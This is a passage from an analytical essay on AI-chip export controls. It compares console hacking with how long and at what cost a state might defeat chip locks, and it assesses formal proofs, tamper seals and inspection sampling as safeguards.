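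Nvidia's public position has been that its chips neither have nor should have kill switches or backdoors, as its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

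On November 30, Nvidia announced stronger oversight of how customers deploy its products. It will require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that Nvidia gave no starting date and that the tool is not a remote off-switch.

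Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Fleet Intelligence may work well for cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a buyer who never intends to deal with Nvidia again doesn't have that reason to run it.

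### What a hobbyist's success proves

If hobbyists can defeat a console, it is tempting to conclude that a state could defeat the controls on an AI chip. The inference that actually holds is narrower. Suppose that hobbyists defeat a protection after working on it for some time. A state that tries at least as hard, with at least the same skill, equipment and access, should on average need no longer to defeat the same protection:

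*t*(state) ≤ *t*(hobbyists)

A state can break any protection that hobbyists have broken, in no more time than they took and possibly much less. When hobbyists have failed to break a protection, their failure doesn't show whether a state could break it or how long that would take. For example, nobody has publicly taken over the PlayStation 5's boot ROM, but an intelligence agency may be able to, or may already have done so.

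A state that wanted to break a chip would have no reason to wait years before starting, so the relevant time is how long the work takes. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted twelve years, but Gaasedelen needed about 26 months to break it, so the bound is about 26 months.

"Trying as hard" is a more demanding condition than it sounds. Many people search a popular console for flaws, and the public mostly hears about those who succeed. Suppose that 200 hobbyists search independently for five hours a week, and that each would need 100 years on average to find a certain flaw. The first of them will find it after about

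100 / 200 = 0.5 years.

Twenty equally skilled professionals working 40 hours a week put in as many hours as 160 of these hobbyists, so they would need about seven and a half months for the same work. Two professionals would need more than six years. A state therefore has to recruit enough capable people, although it can also learn from everything hobbyists publish, and AI agents can now do some of the searching.

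The hardest condition to meet is that the AI chip have the same protection as the console. The Switch was broken through one missing limit in its boot ROM, which implies nothing about the boot ROM of an AI chip. Console breaks still support a weaker, inductive argument. Experienced companies with a strong financial interest in their locks have repeatedly shipped serious errors, so it would be surprising if the makers of AI chips shipped none. However, AI chip makers can study 25 years of other companies' mistakes.

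The Xbox One is probably the fairest comparison because Microsoft designed it to resist glitching by its owner, and a single researcher still defeated it. Anyone who expects an AI chip to resist a state for much longer than 26 months should be able to explain why.

### What makes AI chips harder to defeat

AI chips are much more expensive than consoles. Console hackers can afford to ruin a few machines, but few hobbyists would risk a chip that costs, say, $30,000. A state could destroy 100 of them for $3 million. The price therefore mainly deters the people who might publish a flaw, and a vendor that hears of no attacks may wrongly conclude that its chip is secure. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, which would help replace the free scrutiny that consoles get from hobbyists.

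Inspectors can also visit a data center, whereas console makers do not inspect consoles in customers' homes. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site. But inspectors may miss small groups of smuggled chips, and a state can refuse to let inspectors in.

Vendors also have some power over AI chips through updates. New drivers improve performance and fix faults, and a renewable license would require owners to stay in contact with the vendor, as DirecTV did by changing what its receivers accepted. Without such a license, a chip vendor has less power over a state than Sony has over PlayStation owners, who update because they want games that other companies make. A state can write its own training software to run on the drivers it already has.

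A console hack also has to work on only one machine at a time. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks to train a large model, and a modification could make them less reliable. If each chip had a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that 10,000 chips would all get through the day is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A modification that added one failure a day to a large training cluster would be only a nuisance, because such clusters already fail more often than that. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. Training software regularly saves its progress and restarts from the last copy. Slow start-ups would matter even less, because a server that takes half an hour to start can then run for weeks.

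### What a state has that hobbyists lack

A state can afford laboratories that hobbyists cannot, so attacks inside the silicon, like Tarnovsky's, are a realistic option. It can also try to bribe a vendor's employees or steal the vendor's signing key, and success at either would make even a perfect boot ROM useless.

Secrecy helps a state at least as much. Hobbyists usually want others to use their work, so the vendor finds out and can fix the flaw in later products, as Nintendo did with the Switch. If a state keeps its method secret, the vendor continues to ship chips with the same flaw, and the state can use the method on those too.

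Legal threats have stopped some hobbyists from publishing, but they would hardly affect a state working in its own territory. Sanctions and prosecutions could still reach the state's foreign suppliers.

A state also gains far more from each device. Suppose that an AI chip rents for $2 an hour. In four years of constant use it earns

2 × 24 × 365 × 4 = $70,080,

which is more than 100 times the $600 that Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost. Military or intelligence uses may be worth more than the market price. A modification that would be absurdly expensive for a game console could therefore be a bargain on an AI chip.

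### An hour on each of 100,000 chips

Even if a state can break one chip, it still has to modify enough of them to finish a large training run in a practical amount of time. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is about 79 years with 100 modified chips or 29 days with 100,000.

A state that wants a large cluster might therefore have to treat every chip individually. If the modification takes a technician one hour, 100,000 chips take 100,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the whole job takes

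100,000 / 2,000 = 50 person-years.

A team of 100 technicians could finish in six months. Their wages would come to $5 million at $50 an hour, while the chips would be worth $3 billion at $30,000 each. Accidents would probably cost more than labor, because ruining 2% of the chips would destroy $60 million of hardware. The total would still be just over 2% of the cluster's value.

The one-hour figure is only an assumption, based on the kind of work console owners do with wires and a soldering iron. Servers with AI chips are harder to take apart, and a sealed enclosure would add to the work. If each chip took 20 hours, the job would need 1,000 person-years and cost $100 million in wages, which is still only about 3% of the value of the chips.

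Attacks inside the silicon are hard to scale. If each chip occupied an ion-beam machine for a week, 100,000 chips would need 1,923 machine-years. Even with 100 machines, the work would take 19 years, and by then the chips would be worthless. Scale is a much smaller obstacle for a method that needs an hour per chip at a workbench, and no obstacle for one that needs only a cable or a file.

An expensive method can also lead to a cheap one, as it did with the Xbox 360's drilled disc drives. Let *F* be the cost of discovering a method, *v* the cost of applying it to one chip and *N* the number of chips. The cost per chip is

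*F*/*N* + *v*.

If a state spends $50 million on the discovery and $50 on each of 100,000 chips, it pays $550 per chip. Doubling the cost of discovery raises this to $1,050, which still wouldn't deter anyone from unlocking a $30,000 chip. Designers can do more by raising *v*, the amount spent on each chip after the discovery. For example, they can give every chip its own keys so that what an attacker learns from one chip doesn't unlock another, although this doesn't help if all the chips share an error in their boot ROM.

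### What a proof could remove from the boot code

Some of the errors that opened consoles are now avoidable. Programmers can write a precise statement of what a program must do and have a computer check a mathematical proof that it always does so. For the Switch's USB code, the statement could be that for every requested length *L* from 0 to 65,535,

bytes copied ≤ size of the buffer.

Nvidia's code copied *L* bytes whatever the size of the buffer, so an attempt to prove this statement would have failed and exposed the error before Nvidia made the chip. The same method would have caught the errors in the PlayStation 3 loader, which accepted an oversized revocation list, and the Xbox 360 hypervisor, which checked only half the bits of a number. Boot ROMs are well suited to this method because they are small and nobody can correct them later.

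A proof that the Xbox 360's code gave correct results would not have stopped the timing attack, because the comparison it exploited always gave the right answer. The programmers would also have had to prove that the comparison took the same time for every input. A proof of the PlayStation 3's own code would not have prevented Sony's repeated nonce either, because the error was in Sony's signing software.

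Proving code correct doesn't protect it from glitches, because the proof assumes that the processor executes each instruction as its manual describes, and a glitch makes that assumption false for an instant. The code that GliGli attacked was correct, and as far as anyone knows, the Xbox One's boot ROM was too.

Designers can extend a proof to some faults. They might prove, for example, that the chip will not start unsigned code even if the processor skips any single instruction. But Gaasedelen used two glitches. The Xbox One's security processor executes about 300,000 instructions in the boot ROM, which gives

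300,000 × 299,999 / 2 ≈ 45 billion

possible pairs of skipped instructions. A proof need not examine them one at a time, but it covers only the kinds of fault its authors thought of. A real glitch can also put a zero in a register or send the processor to an address the attacker chose. Proofs would still be valuable, because without errors in the code a state would have to use physical methods, which take time on every chip and can leave traces.

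### Prevention, delay, cost and evidence

How strong a chip's protections must be depends on their purpose. The most ambitious aim is to prevent tampering, which CNAS calls tamper-proofing and treats as a goal for later generations of chips. Consoles offer little evidence that this is achievable. Even the Xbox One's designers did not try to stop every attack, and they expected attackers with much less money than a state.

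Delay is a more realistic goal, and it can be enough because chips become outdated. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a chip that an attacker unlocks four years after its release is a quarter as fast as the newest. Microsoft benefited from delay with the Xbox One, but it learned from Gaasedelen's talk that its lock had failed. A government that relies on delay has to guess when the lock has been broken.

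Another aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker's next-best option. Mollman reports that lawmakers worry Chinese companies can already get restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use them remotely. If a buyer can rent the same computing power abroad, a lock that costs a few thousand dollars per chip to break may be enough to make renting more attractive. A military program that must keep its work at home would pay far more to break the lock.

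Tamper evidence means that interference with a chip can be detected afterwards, even if nothing prevented it. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for chip controls and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material. CNAS also thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware.

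With this standard, the scale of an attack works against the attacker, because 100,000 modified chips are 100,000 pieces of evidence. Suppose that a state has modified a share *f* of its chips, that inspectors examine *m* chips at random, and that they recognize a modified one with probability *q*. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − *fq*)*ᵐ*.

If the state has modified 10% of its chips and inspectors detect half of the modified chips they examine, examining 50 chips gives them a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are modified, they need to examine about 600 chips for a 95% chance. Inspectors can succeed with seals that are far from perfect, provided they choose which chips to examine and the state has declared all its chips.

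Inspectors need evidence that the owner can't forge. An attacker who controls the software that writes a chip's reports can make them look normal, as hobbyists did by modifying the firmware of the Xbox 360's disc drive. A better enclosure erases the chip's secret key when someone opens it, so the chip can no longer identify itself as intact. But this only reveals that someone opened the case, and many console breaks didn't require opening it.

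| Break | Would a proof of the device's code have prevented it? | Would a seal on the case have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, USB request without a length limit | yes | no |
| PlayStation 3, oversized revocation list | yes | no |
| Xbox 360, timing attack | only if the proof covered timing | yes |
| Xbox 360, reset glitch | no | yes |
| Xbox One, two voltage glitches | no | yes |
| PlayStation 3, repeated nonce | no | no |
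| Nvidia RTX 3060, approved test driver | no | no |

A seal complements a proof because it can reveal glitches that the proof cannot rule out. Neither would have helped with the last two breaks, which came from mistakes in how the vendor signed its software. AI chip controls would need equally careful protection at the company that signs the licenses and firmware.

The usefulness of tamper evidence also depends on what happens after inspectors find it. CNAS distinguishes between covertly and openly adversarial settings. A state that wants to appear compliant has reason to fear discovery, but one that expels the inspectors does not care about broken seals. Only the chips' resistance to tampering then limits what it can do. If it has already worked out a method in secret on a few chips, the remaining delay is the time it takes to modify the rest. In the example of 100,000 chips at one hour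 each, 500 technicians would need about five weeks.
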